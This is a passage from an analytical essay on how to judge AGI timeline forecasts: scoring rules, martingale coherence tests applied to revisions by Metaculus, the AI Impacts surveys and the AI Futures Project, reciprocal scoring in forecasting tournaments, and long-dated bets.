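Two forecasts that agree up to the evaluation date get the same censored score even if they differ afterward, so a score in 2030 can't settle a dispute about the 2050s. Jonkers and colleagues make the same point about patients. If a study follows them for two years, a five-year prediction necessarily relies on extrapolation, and no score based on the study can check it.

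Taggart and colleagues explain that the censored CRPS measures how useful a forecast is to people whose decisions depend on dates before the evaluation date. In their simulation, the choice of evaluation date changes the ranking of two forecasters. Omar, who predicts too late but has good information, beats Muli at month 6 (0.380 against 0.440; lower scores are better), and Muli beats Omar at month 12 (0.920 against 0.943). If Omar and Muli were forecasting AGI over decades instead of failures over months, a government preparing for the next few years and a pension fund planning for mid-century could reasonably choose different forecasters.

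The two-year wait lowered our confidence in A, but it bears on later decades only through A's assumption that the yearly chance is constant. Suppose forecaster C agrees with A about the first two years but then expects progress to stop for good, so that the chance of AGI ever arriving is only 24%. After two years without AGI, C's log score is 0.277, the same as A's. A now expects AGI within about five more years, while C expects it never to arrive, and the choice between them depends entirely on whether there are good reasons to think progress will continue.

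## Testing a forecaster by how the forecast is revised

Forecasters publish new dates before the outcome is known, some of them every few months. A grader can check these revisions against one rule without knowing whether AGI ever arrives. A forecaster's probability for a fixed event today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later.

Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to "AGI by 2035" and thinks next year's news is equally likely to leave that number at 40% or raise it to 60%. The average of the two is 50%, so the forecaster should already say 50%. Mathematicians call a sequence that obeys this rule a martingale. A forecast can still rise or fall by any amount, as long as the possible rises and falls cancel out when weighted by their probabilities.

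### Comparing movement with certainty gained

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) turns this rule into a test. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, and uncertainty is π(1 − π), where π is the current probability. Uncertainty is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a coherent forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

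The proof is short. If a forecast goes from π to π′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′).

The forecaster already knows π, so 2π − 1 is a fixed number. The rule makes π − π′ zero on average, so the product is also zero on average, as is the total over many revisions.

Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 manuscript illustrates this with someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and forecasts the probability that both are heads. The forecast starts at 25%. If the first toss is a tail, it drops to 0%, a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is a head, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

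Too much movement, on average, suggests that a forecaster overreacts to news or forgets what they knew before it, while too little suggests underreaction or attachment to a first opinion. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved a lot on one event also tended to move a lot on others, so the excess looks like a personal trait. On the betting exchange Betfair, the movement in prices for sporting events was close to the fall in uncertainty once Augenblick and Rabin had removed rapid fluctuations.

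*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. AI forecasters get a great deal of weak evidence, such as each month's benchmark scores, so most of the time their forecasts seem more likely to move too much than too little.

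A forecaster can pass the test without knowing anything. Someone who says 50% every year until the answer is obvious shows no movement and no fall in uncertainty before the final jump, which adds 0.25 to each. The test also can't detect errors in revisions that start from exactly 50%, because 2π − 1 is then zero.

### Why a coherent median moves back

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as "AGI by 2035". It does not apply to the median date.

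Forecaster A from the scoring example gives AGI a constant yearly chance of about 13%, which puts the median five years away. After a year without AGI, A's median is still five years away, so it has moved from year 5 to year 6. A's probability of arrival by year 5 has fallen from 50% to about 43%.

That fall is coherent because it was balanced by a small chance of a much larger rise. At the start, A gave a 12.9% chance that AGI would come in the first year, which would have raised the probability to 100%, and an 87.1% chance that it would not, which lowers the probability to 42.6%. The weighted average is 0.129 × 100% + 0.871 × 42.6% = 50%, which is A's starting probability.

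If AGI keeps not arriving, A's forecasts look like this:

| Years passed without AGI | A's median | A's probability of AGI by year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | year 5 | 50% |
| 1 | year 6 | 43% |
| 2 | year 7 | 34% |
| 3 | year 8 | 24% |
| 4 | year 9 | 13% |
| 5 | year 10 | 0% |

Coherence requires a forecast's average change to be zero, but rises and falls don't have to be equally frequent. A critic could object that A has pushed back its forecast date for AGI five times in five years, which would have a chance of 1 in 32 if postponements were like coin tosses. But A gave this sequence a 50% chance from the start.

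How far the median should move depends on the shape of the forecaster's probability distribution. If the forecaster gave the milestone a 20% chance of arriving in a period that has now passed without it, the new median is the date by which the original forecast gave a 60% chance of arrival, halfway between 20% and 100%. A forecaster who was nearly sure of 2040 should hardly move the median after an uneventful 2027, while one whose distribution has a long right tail may have to move it later by more than the time that has passed.

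A forecaster who publishes only a date can't be tested on revisions. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of published averages, however erratic, is likely under some pattern of news. Swings between 0.01 and 0.99 would be remarkable for a probability but trivial for a quantity that can range from −1,000 to 1,000. A grader needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was about the quantity, and neither an average nor a median date alone shows this.

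### Metaculus and the surveys of researchers

The Metaculus median for "weakly general" AI moved back 16 months between August 2025 and late July 2026, from April 2027 to August 2028, which looks like a loss of confidence among the forecasters.

The crowd's earlier curve makes that doubtful. A straight line from its 25% date, in January 2026, to its median puts the probability of arrival by late July 2026 at about 36%. The question was still open then, so the new median should fall where the old curve reached 68%, around the middle of 2029, or a few months earlier if the curve flattened gradually. The actual median in July 2026 was earlier than this, so the crowd moved its date back by less than the passage of time alone required. Apparently that year's news made its members more optimistic about fast progress, even though their published date moved later.

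This calculation treats the crowd as one person, although people join, leave and fail to update their forecasts. It is still fairer than comparing two medians. The recent delay is also small compared with the earlier shift toward shorter timelines, when, according to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus estimates fell from about 50 years to about five.

The passing of time has much less effect on the forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys, because their medians are decades away. Sarma and colleagues report that the median for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047. An uneventful year would normally move such a date slightly later, so the change must come from news or from noise in the answers.

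The changes in the survey medians could well be noise. Between 2016 and 2022, the median for full automation of labor moved 26 years later, from 2138 to 2164, while the median for high-level machine intelligence hardly moved. In 2023, the full-automation median moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. Each survey also had its own pool of respondents, so a change in the median doesn't show that anyone revised a forecast. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question about the same milestone can shift answers by 10 to 15 years, as much as the 13-year change they treat as a signal. Wording can't explain that change if both surveys asked the question the same way, but Alexander suspected that many respondents had no firm opinions, and such respondents had little to revise.

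### Revisions at the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI surpasses people within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, have kept an unusually full record of how their views changed. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

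Kokotajlo's median forecast was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 in November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. It then rose to 2028 in February 2025 and to December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then rose to 2035 by November 2025.

The early entries are not strictly comparable. The 2070 figure is a guess based on Kokotajlo's 30% forecast for 2040, and the November 2020 entry refers to a "point of no return" instead of AGI. The record usually includes reasons for the later revisions, and many of those reasons are not news about AI.

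| Revision | Median before and after | Reasons given | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, July 2022 | 2060 to 2050 | Faster progress than he expected on two benchmarks | News |
| Lifland, December 2024 | 2035 to 2032 | Early results from the group's model; high scores on a test of AI research engineering | Model and news |
| Kokotajlo, February 2025 | 2027 to 2028 | A colleague's argument, and probably slower gains from larger training runs | Argument and news |
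| Lifland, July 2025 | 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the model; evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down | Model and news |
| Lifland, November 2025 | 2033 to 2035 | Interim results from a new model | Model |

Press coverage also confused the forecast's most likely year with its median. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that the scenario's dates matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but that this median had moved later by the time of publication. The team still regarded 2027 as one of the most likely single years. In January 2026, AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared this most likely year with the group's new median and reported the whole difference as a delay. Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years later since April 2025, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

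A forecast can also change while its median stays the same. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 in both December 2022 and January 2025. If he had thought the yearly chance of AGI was constant, two years without AGI should have moved his median to 2029. Keeping it at 2027 required either evidence that AGI was closer than he had thought or a belief that the yearly chance was rising steeply.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) again moved both men's medians for AGI earlier, this time by about a year and a half. Part of the change came from new evidence that recent models could complete longer tasks than expected. But the group had also switched to a new version of the test that measures task length, and Kokotajlo had lowered his requirement for fully automated coding. He now required an AI to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person one year, rather than three.

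*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the August revision, moved the forecast dates slightly earlier and changed what they meant. From then on, AI Futures Project forecast when milestones would arrive if progress went as fast as technically feasible, for example without government intervention. Only some of the authors had been assuming this before.

A forecast can change because its assumptions changed, without the forecaster learning anything. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance that somebody slows AI progress down, and puts the chance of AGI by 2029 at 20% if that happens and 50% if it doesn't. Their overall forecast is 42.5%, but it rises to 50% if they assume no slowdown. A coherence test has to exclude this change, because the two numbers describe different events.

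Corrections to a model are harder to classify. A forecaster who knows that corrections tend to go one way should allow for them in advance, even without knowing what they will be. Lifland did this in 2025. The group's model predicted superhuman coding in December 2028, but he set his own median at 2030 because he expected the model to have unknown faults. In August 2026 he thought 2030 still looked closer to the truth, according to AI Futures Project.

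### The November 2026 revision

The largest recent change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

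Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast mainly because of a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

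Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but argued that people should have made much of it months earlier. He asked what they had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to find. This is a charge of incoherence, because a forecaster who could foresee the report's effect should have revised before it came out. The August forecast partly answers the charge. The group had given the result a probability under 4%, so it was surprised, and even a coherent forecaster is sometimes surprised. The low probability is instead evidence against the August model, and its authors went looking for what was wrong with it.

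It's harder to say whether the revision was the right size. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders can't tell whether it was strong or the kind of weak evidence that people tend to overrate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam cites contrary figures from OpenAI. The length of real internal tasks that its AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would suggest.

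### What one forecaster's history can show

A single forecast history can in principle fail the movement test. If the forecaster is coherent, a forecast that starts at 50% has an expected total movement of 0.25. Because movement can't be negative, the chance of a total above 5 is then at most 5%. Augenblick and Rabin lower that cutoff to about 2.07 with a harder proof, and their numerical work suggests the true cutoff is near 1.31.

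No AI forecaster discussed here comes close to 2.07. Even if Kokotajlo had gone from 50% to 100% on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, that would have added only 0.25. Reaching 2.07 takes nine swings of 50 percentage points or 52 swings of 20 points, and 52 swings would take 13 years for a group that revises quarterly.

Too little movement is even weaker evidence of incoherence. After five years without AGI, forecaster A's probability of arrival by year 5 has fallen from 50% to 0% with a total movement of only 0.05, while uncertainty has fallen by 0.25. A seems to have revised too little, but A's forecasts were coherent throughout. Augenblick and Rabin make the same point with a politician who will win the election unless he commits a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances slightly, and the total movement can be arbitrarily small.

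A run of revisions toward earlier dates needs more explanation, because time passing without the milestone pushes forecasts later. Lifland made five such revisions in a row between 2021 and April 2025. In 2021 he gave a little over 10% to transformative AI by 2036, in July 2022 he gave about 20%, and by mid-2024 his median for AGI was 2035. If we treat transformative AI and AGI as the same event, his probability rose from about 10% to just over 50%. A coherent forecaster who starts at 10% has at most a one-in-five chance of ever reaching 50%, since otherwise the average of the later forecasts would exceed 10%. Lifland's record is therefore mildly surprising for a coherent forecaster, but far from proof of bias. It also attracts attention partly because the change was so large, and people whose forecasts barely move are less likely to write about them.

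When many forecasters revise in the same direction, their agreement adds little evidence. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift toward earlier dates is more credible because surveys, prediction markets and forecasting models all show it. But the people behind all three were watching the same language models improve, so their revisions may all reflect one large surprise. Past revisions toward earlier dates also do not justify assuming that forecasts will keep getting earlier. A forecaster who expects that next year they will assign a higher probability to AGI by 2035 should assign that higher probability now.

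A stronger test would pool many forecasters' probabilities for many fixed events with different causes. Augenblick and Rabin advise using their main test only on data with a total movement of at least 3, equivalent to 300 revisions of ten percentage points each. Forecasts about AGI alone could supply that many revisions, but a single breakthrough might cause most of them.

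## Tournaments for questions that will not resolve in time

Two forecasters can both revise their forecasts coherently and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Forecasting tournaments compare forecasters by asking them the same questions and ranking their scores, which works well when the questions resolve within about a year. For a milestone that may be decades away, organizers have to reward something they can observe sooner, such as how well entrants predict one another's forecasts.

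### Scores relative to other entrants

A raw score depends on the questions as well as the forecaster. A Brier score of 0.05 is poor on questions with nearly certain answers and excellent on close elections. Metaculus allows for this with two scores based on ln *p*, which is the log score without its minus sign, so higher is better. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the Baseline score compares a forecast with chance, which on a yes/no question means 50%, and that the Peer score compares it with everyone else's forecasts on the same question:

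Baseline score = 100 × (ln p − ln 0.5) / ln 2

Peer score = 100 × (ln p − the average of ln p among the other entrants)

Suppose three people forecast a question that resolves "yes":

| Forecaster | Probability of "yes" | Baseline score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | +68 | +49 |
| Ben | 60% | +26 | +6 |
| Cleo | 40% | −32 | −55 |

Peer scores always add up to zero. If all three had said 95%, each would have a Baseline score of +93 and a Peer score of zero, because the question was easy and nobody did better than anyone else.

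Metaculus scores a forecast of a date by the probability density it gave the actual date, and the Baseline score compares that density with a flat distribution over the question's range of dates. Suppose the range runs to 2200 and AGI arrives in 2035. Almost every entrant will have beaten the flat distribution, so a good Baseline score will mean little, but the Peer score will still separate the entrants.

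Entrants score zero on any question they skip. Under the Peer score, zero is also what they would get for matching the average of the others, so they lose no points by skipping subjects they know little about. But Metaculus ranks people by their total score, so an excellent forecaster who answers ten questions can finish behind a fairly good one who answers a hundred. To compare AI models that have answered different questions, Metaculus instead uses the differences in score between pairs of models.

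Milestone questions need a further correction because they can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. Metaculus gives the example of Alex, who has a 20% chance of losing a job at this week's performance review and otherwise a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% afterward. If Metaculus averaged the score only over the weeks before the question resolved, an honest forecaster would have an expected Baseline score of 36, while someone who forecast 99% this week and 5% afterward would have 68, because if Alex lost the job this week, only the 99% forecast would be scored. Metaculus therefore averages over the whole year and counts the weeks after resolution as zero, which gives the honest forecaster an expected score of 56 and the exaggerator 48.

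### Why a prize for first place rewards exaggeration

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts when entrants want the best expected score. If only the winner gets a prize, entrants want the best chance of finishing first, and honest forecasts can be a poor way to get it.

Suppose 101 people enter a contest with 20 independent questions, and all of them correctly believe that each event has a 70% chance. If everyone says 70%, they all tie, and each has about a 1% chance of winning the prize. An entrant who instead says 80% every time has a worse expected Brier score, 0.22 against 0.21, but has about a 24% chance of beating everyone else, which happens if at least 16 of the events occur. Other entrants can make the same calculation, and then the winner is whoever exaggerated in the direction that turned out to be right.

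Metaculus divides its prize money among many entrants, in proportion to the square of each person's total Peer score, and pays nothing for a negative total. It describes this method as essentially proper if a tournament has enough independent questions. The reason is that squaring rewards luck as well as skill. If an entrant's Peer scores average *m* per question with a standard deviation of *s*, the expected square of the total over *n* independent questions is

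n²m² + ns².

Exaggeration lowers *m* and raises *s*. With an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 40, the two terms are equal at 64 questions. Exaggeration can help a forecaster in a much shorter tournament, where the second term dominates, but honesty is the better strategy in a much longer one, where the first term dominates.

### Twenty questions with one cause

Questions about AI are often strongly correlated. Suppose a tournament asks in January whether AI systems will reach certain scores on twenty benchmarks by December. If a new training method raises all twenty scores, the entrants who expected fast progress will appear to have made twenty good forecasts, although they were right about only one thing.

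If the correlation between any two questions' errors is ρ, then *n* questions measure a forecaster's average error only as precisely as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the twenty benchmark questions are worth about four independent questions, and with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth about two. Adding more of the same kind hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which is five questions in the first case and two in the second. Separating a good 70% forecaster from a bad 60% one took roughly 250 independent questions in the earlier example, so no number of benchmark questions with a correlation of 0.2 would be enough.

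Metaculus typically lowers the weight of questions that are highly correlated with others in the same tournament. This stops a group of benchmark questions from deciding the ranking, but to learn more about the entrants, the organizers still need questions whose outcomes have other causes, such as questions about chip exports, company revenue or regulation.

### Paying people to predict each other

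None of these scores can be calculated until a question resolves. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, a preprint, proposed a way to pay forecasters within days even if the answer is decades away or will never be known. It works as follows:

1. The organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two groups that cannot communicate.
2. Members of each group research the question, discuss it among themselves, and individually predict the other group's median forecast.
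3. The organizer calculates both medians.
4. The organizer pays each person according to the squared distance between that person's prediction and the other group's median, with more money for smaller distances.

Suppose the question is when AGI will arrive and the second group's median is 2041. A member of the first group who wrote 2043 has a squared error of 4, and one who wrote 2051 has a squared error of 100.

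Payment depends only on whether the two groups agree, so the designers have to explain why anyone would aim for the truth. The groups can't coordinate on an arbitrary number. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* gives the argument that if everyone expects the others to try to be accurate, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on.

Karger and colleagues use an example to show what could go wrong. Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people will die from pandemics over the next century, and each gets a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Each of these is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their answer alone, so all three could make no effort and still get the prize.

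For the lazy equilibria to disappear, at least one forecaster, say Anna, must always do the full work, and the others must know that such a person is taking part. Everyone must also believe that people who do the full work will reach the same answer, and the prize must be worth the effort. Bob and Charlie then have to do the work too, because otherwise their answers won't match Anna's.

Real forecasters have other reasons to report something other than what they believe. They might think the other group is biased and imitate the bias, or they might have a friend in the other group. The designers try to prevent this by recruiting people known for accuracy and keeping the membership secret. Forecasters might also ignore evidence that they think the other group has missed. Karger and colleagues answer that large groups miss little. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding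 an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That seems too optimistic for AI timelines, because some of the best evidence is inside companies, and 50 outsiders would probably all miss it.

Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model in which forecasters care about the truth, with weight α, and about matching the others' average, with weight π. The best report is then

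(α × own best estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π).

In the model, each forecaster's research gives an estimate that is right on average, and nobody has a prior opinion. Each forecaster's own estimate is therefore their best guess of what the others will say, so reporting it honestly is the best strategy whatever the weights.

This changes if the forecasters share a starting point. Suppose everyone has seen a published AGI forecast of 2040, and one person's own research, which is equally reliable, points to 2030. That person should believe 2035. The others have seen the published forecast but not this person's research, so their average will probably be closer to 2040. If everyone cares equally about truth and matching the others, this person will report about 2036.7 under the formula. If they care nine times as much about matching, the report will be about 2039. AI forecasters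 do share published estimates, so reciprocal scoring could move their forecasts toward what is already well known. Discussion within large groups reduces this effect because it spreads what individuals have found.

### The experiments

Karger and colleagues tested the idea in June 2021 on questions that would resolve at the end of the month. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, the oil price, the S&P 500 and the temperature in New York and Sydney. In one group, they promised $100 each to the five people with the best Brier scores. In another, they promised the same prize to the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of superforecasters, who had been selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments. In a control group, a lottery chose the five winners. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

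The main measure was the squared error of each person's median forecast. Karger and colleagues rescaled it so that the control group's average was zero and lower scores were better.

| Group | People | Typical error of median forecasts | Typical error across five percentiles | Typical time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Brier score | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
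| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On the main measure, reciprocal scoring did as well as the Brier score (*p* = 0.40) and better than the lottery (*p* = 0.001), but the study could still have missed a moderate loss of accuracy. Measured by averages instead of medians, the improvement over the control group was 0.18 for the Brier group and 0.12 for the reciprocal group, and the difference between the two has a standard error of about 0.07.

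The reciprocal group did worse than the Brier group on the measure that used all five percentiles (*p* = 0.03), but that measure is flawed. It squares the distance between each percentile and the outcome, so an honest 95th percentile, which should usually be well above the outcome, incurs a large penalty. Forecasters would score best by giving the same number for all five percentiles. The reciprocal group often gave wider ranges. For new COVID-19 cases in India, its typical range was about 65,000 to 197,000, against 74,000 to 158,000 in the Brier group. Some of its worse score may therefore come from the penalty on wide ranges.

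This experiment shows that people will work about as hard to match experts' forecasts as to match actual outcomes. It is weaker evidence about long-run forecasts, because the questions resolved within four weeks and the experts were known to be good at questions like these.

The other experiment was closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues had two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters each predict the other's estimates of American COVID-19 deaths under current conditions and under 13 possible policies. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies by lives saved in 2020 in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83.

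In an anonymous survey afterward, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, though they put the average difference at only 15%. Seven respondents said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. The incentive to match others evidently affected some reports, even among forecasters chosen for their track records.

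### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to predict other people's predictions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. They forecast dangers up to 2100 and dozens of nearer-term events.

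*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, March 2022), a design paper, had proposed "shadowing" each long-run question. A participant forecasts the event itself, which nobody can score for years, and also predicts the other group's median, which the organizers can score almost immediately. This separates what people believe from what they think others believe, so a dissenter can record both.

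The XPT likewise collected both kinds of forecast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament offered bonuses to participants who accurately predicted the others' forecasts and wrote persuasive explanations. Unlike the pure form of reciprocal scoring, it encouraged the experts and superforecasters to debate, but few changed their minds. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

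The participants who were best at predicting others gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. People who understand other views may have better judgment, in which case their lower estimates deserve more weight. But people tend to assume that others think as they do. A participant who thought extinction had a 1% chance would make only a small error by assuming that superforecasters agreed, while one who thought it had a 40% chance would make a large one. The people with low estimates could therefore have scored well just because their views were common. The institute plans to test which explanation is right by comparing these scores with accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050.

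### When the consensus is wrong

In the COVID-19 experiment, a careful consensus was far too low. The two teams' combined median forecast for American deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and they gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. By 29 September 2021, the United States had already reported almost 317,000. Their forecast for 2020 was closer, at 280,000 deaths compared with an actual total of just under 379,000. Forecasters who expected the true figures and knew the other team's views would have earned more by reporting the lower numbers.

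The same could happen with AI timelines. When the Metaculus crowd still expected AGI in about 50 years, reciprocal scoring against its forecast would have ranked someone who said five years near the bottom, even though the crowd later agreed.

In their 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between groups doesn't guarantee truth and may come from shared misconceptions. They call reciprocal scoring a "silver standard" and say it should earn credibility only by reducing noise or bias, or by predicting things that can be checked. They also argue that delayed feedback makes people careless, and predict that accuracy will fall more slowly over longer horizons if forecasters are rewarded quickly. They had not yet tested this prediction.

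This is a good defense of using the method to get careful work out of forecasters, but a much weaker defense of using the scores to decide which timeline forecaster is right. The method's authority depends on the target group's, and superforecasters earned theirs mostly on short-run questions. If someone disagrees with that group about AGI in 2045, a low reciprocal score shows either that their view is unusual (if they reported their own view) or that they misjudged the group (if they tried to predict its answer), but not that they are wrong about AGI.

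### Bets that pay after many years

Bets don't reward agreement in this way, because a dissenter who turns out to be right gets paid. But the payment may take decades, and for some outcomes it may come too late to be useful.

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Yudkowsky could not collect winnings if the world ended, so Caplan paid him $100 upfront. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

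The terms are even odds only for someone who values a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar in 2017. In Yudkowsky's position, that person should accept only if the chance of doom is above 50%. Someone who discounts future money by 4% a year should accept if the chance is above 17%, and at 5.5% a year the bet is worth taking even with no chance of doom. An observer therefore can't work out Yudkowsky's probability from the bet without knowing how he values future money.

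Caplan's side of the bet is even less informative. If the world survives and Yudkowsky pays, Caplan earns about 5.5% a year above inflation. If the world ends, he loses the $100, but it would have been worthless even if he had saved it. So whatever he thinks of the risk from AI, the bet beats saving if he trusts Yudkowsky to pay and his other investments would earn less than that.

Prediction markets have the same problems on a larger scale. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2040 if AGI has arrived by then, and traders think the chance is 60%. If they could earn 4% a year elsewhere and the market pays no interest on their money, they would pay only about 35 cents for the contract in late 2026. Long shots tend to be overpriced for the same reason, since few people would tie up their money to correct the price. If a contract for an event costs 6 cents, a trader who thinks the event is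 practically impossible can bet against it for 94 cents and get back a dollar 14 years later, a return of less than half a percent a year.

Even if a market pays interest on deposits, its payouts may be worth less to traders after AGI. If traders expect money to be half as useful then, because they will be either very rich or dead, a 60% belief in AGI supports a price of only about 43%. The more change traders expect from AGI, the further the price falls below the probability they assign to it.

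Karger and colleagues (2022) prefer polls in which forecasters give probabilities and are scored on them to prediction markets. They cite earlier research in which such polls tended to beat markets on questions lasting months or years, and they argue that polls better identify skilled forecasters. But for questions that last decades, poll organizers still need something to score in the meantime.

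### Early questions that should change the long-run forecast

A tournament can instead ask about nearer events whose outcomes ought to change the long-run forecast. Karger and colleagues' 2022 paper gives an AI example with illustrative numbers. The early question is whether AI will score above 70% by 2030 on APPS, a set of programming problems. If it does, the chance that the world economy grows by more than 15% a year by 2045 is 45%; otherwise it is 10%. The paper also considers whether the Boston Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series, which is no help to this forecast because the chance of such growth is 15% either way.

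To rank candidate questions, they ask a panel of superforecasters for both conditional probabilities and calculate an Evidence Ratio, which is the difference between the panel's average forecasts in the two cases divided by how much the panelists disagree within each case. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points in both cases, the programming question has a ratio of 35/10, or 3.5. If it is 20 points, the ratio falls to 1.75. A good question therefore has to produce different average forecasts in the two cases and bring the forecasters closer together once they know the answer.

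The ratio doesn't account for how likely each answer is. Karger and colleagues give the example of a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, which would greatly raise the chance of human extinction but is too improbable to be a useful early question. The measure of movement from the previous section does account for this probability. If the two answers to the programming question are equally likely, the growth forecast starts at 27.5% and moves up or down by 17.5 points. The expected squared movement is 0.031, about 15% of the initial uncertainty. If the early event had only a 1% chance and the same 35-point gap, the expected squared movement would be about 25 times smaller.

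Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as claims about causes. Karger, Monrad and colleagues point out that someone could expect more COVID-19 deaths in a year with a mask mandate than in a year without one, and still believe that masks save lives, because governments impose mandates when deaths are high. Likewise, someone could assign a higher probability to AGI by 2035 if Congress passes a strict licensing law, because rapid progress would lead Congress to act. That forecast can be used to update a timeline if the law passes, but it would be a bad argument against the law.

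The tournament can score the forecast about APPS in 2030. In 2045 it can score whichever of the 45% and 10% figures applied to the actual APPS result, but it can never score the other. If the panel was wrong about how programming ability relates to growth, the APPS result will move everyone's forecast in the wrong direction, or by too much.

Still, conditional forecasts commit people in advance to specific revisions, which bets and reciprocal scoring don't do. Suppose a forecaster said 45% if AI passed the test and 10% if it failed. If AI passes and the forecaster stays at 27.5%, they need to point to other news that offset the increase, or admit that the test mattered less to them than they had claimed.

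## Whether accuracy on near-term questions identifies better timeline forecasters

Conditional forecasts are still rare, so many people judge AGI forecasters by what else they have predicted correctly. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, did this in 2026 when it charted how several researchers' AGI timelines had changed. The post's author preferred to learn from these researchers rather than from more famous people because "I think they have the best track records". Nobody has a track record on AGI itself, so this reasoning depends on proxy questions, which resolve soon and are meant to show who is likely to be right about AGI.

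*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first AI Impacts survey, suggested judging forecasters by their accuracy on near-term questions. Its respondents expected AI to reach many smaller milestones within ten years, and the outcomes would show which respondents were reliable. Expertise in AI isn't a good substitute for this evidence. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the researchers in the 2023 survey were not known to have unusual forecasting skill. They also disagreed so widely on many questions that most of them must have been far from the truth.

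### From a past record to a future date

If one forecaster has beaten another on proxy questions, we should expect a smaller lead on the milestone, for two reasons. Part of the lead was luck, and part of the skill may not carry over. In the simplest statistical model,

expected lead on the milestone = observed lead × reliability × transfer.

Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from lasting differences in skill. It equals

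σ² / (σ² + ε²/n),

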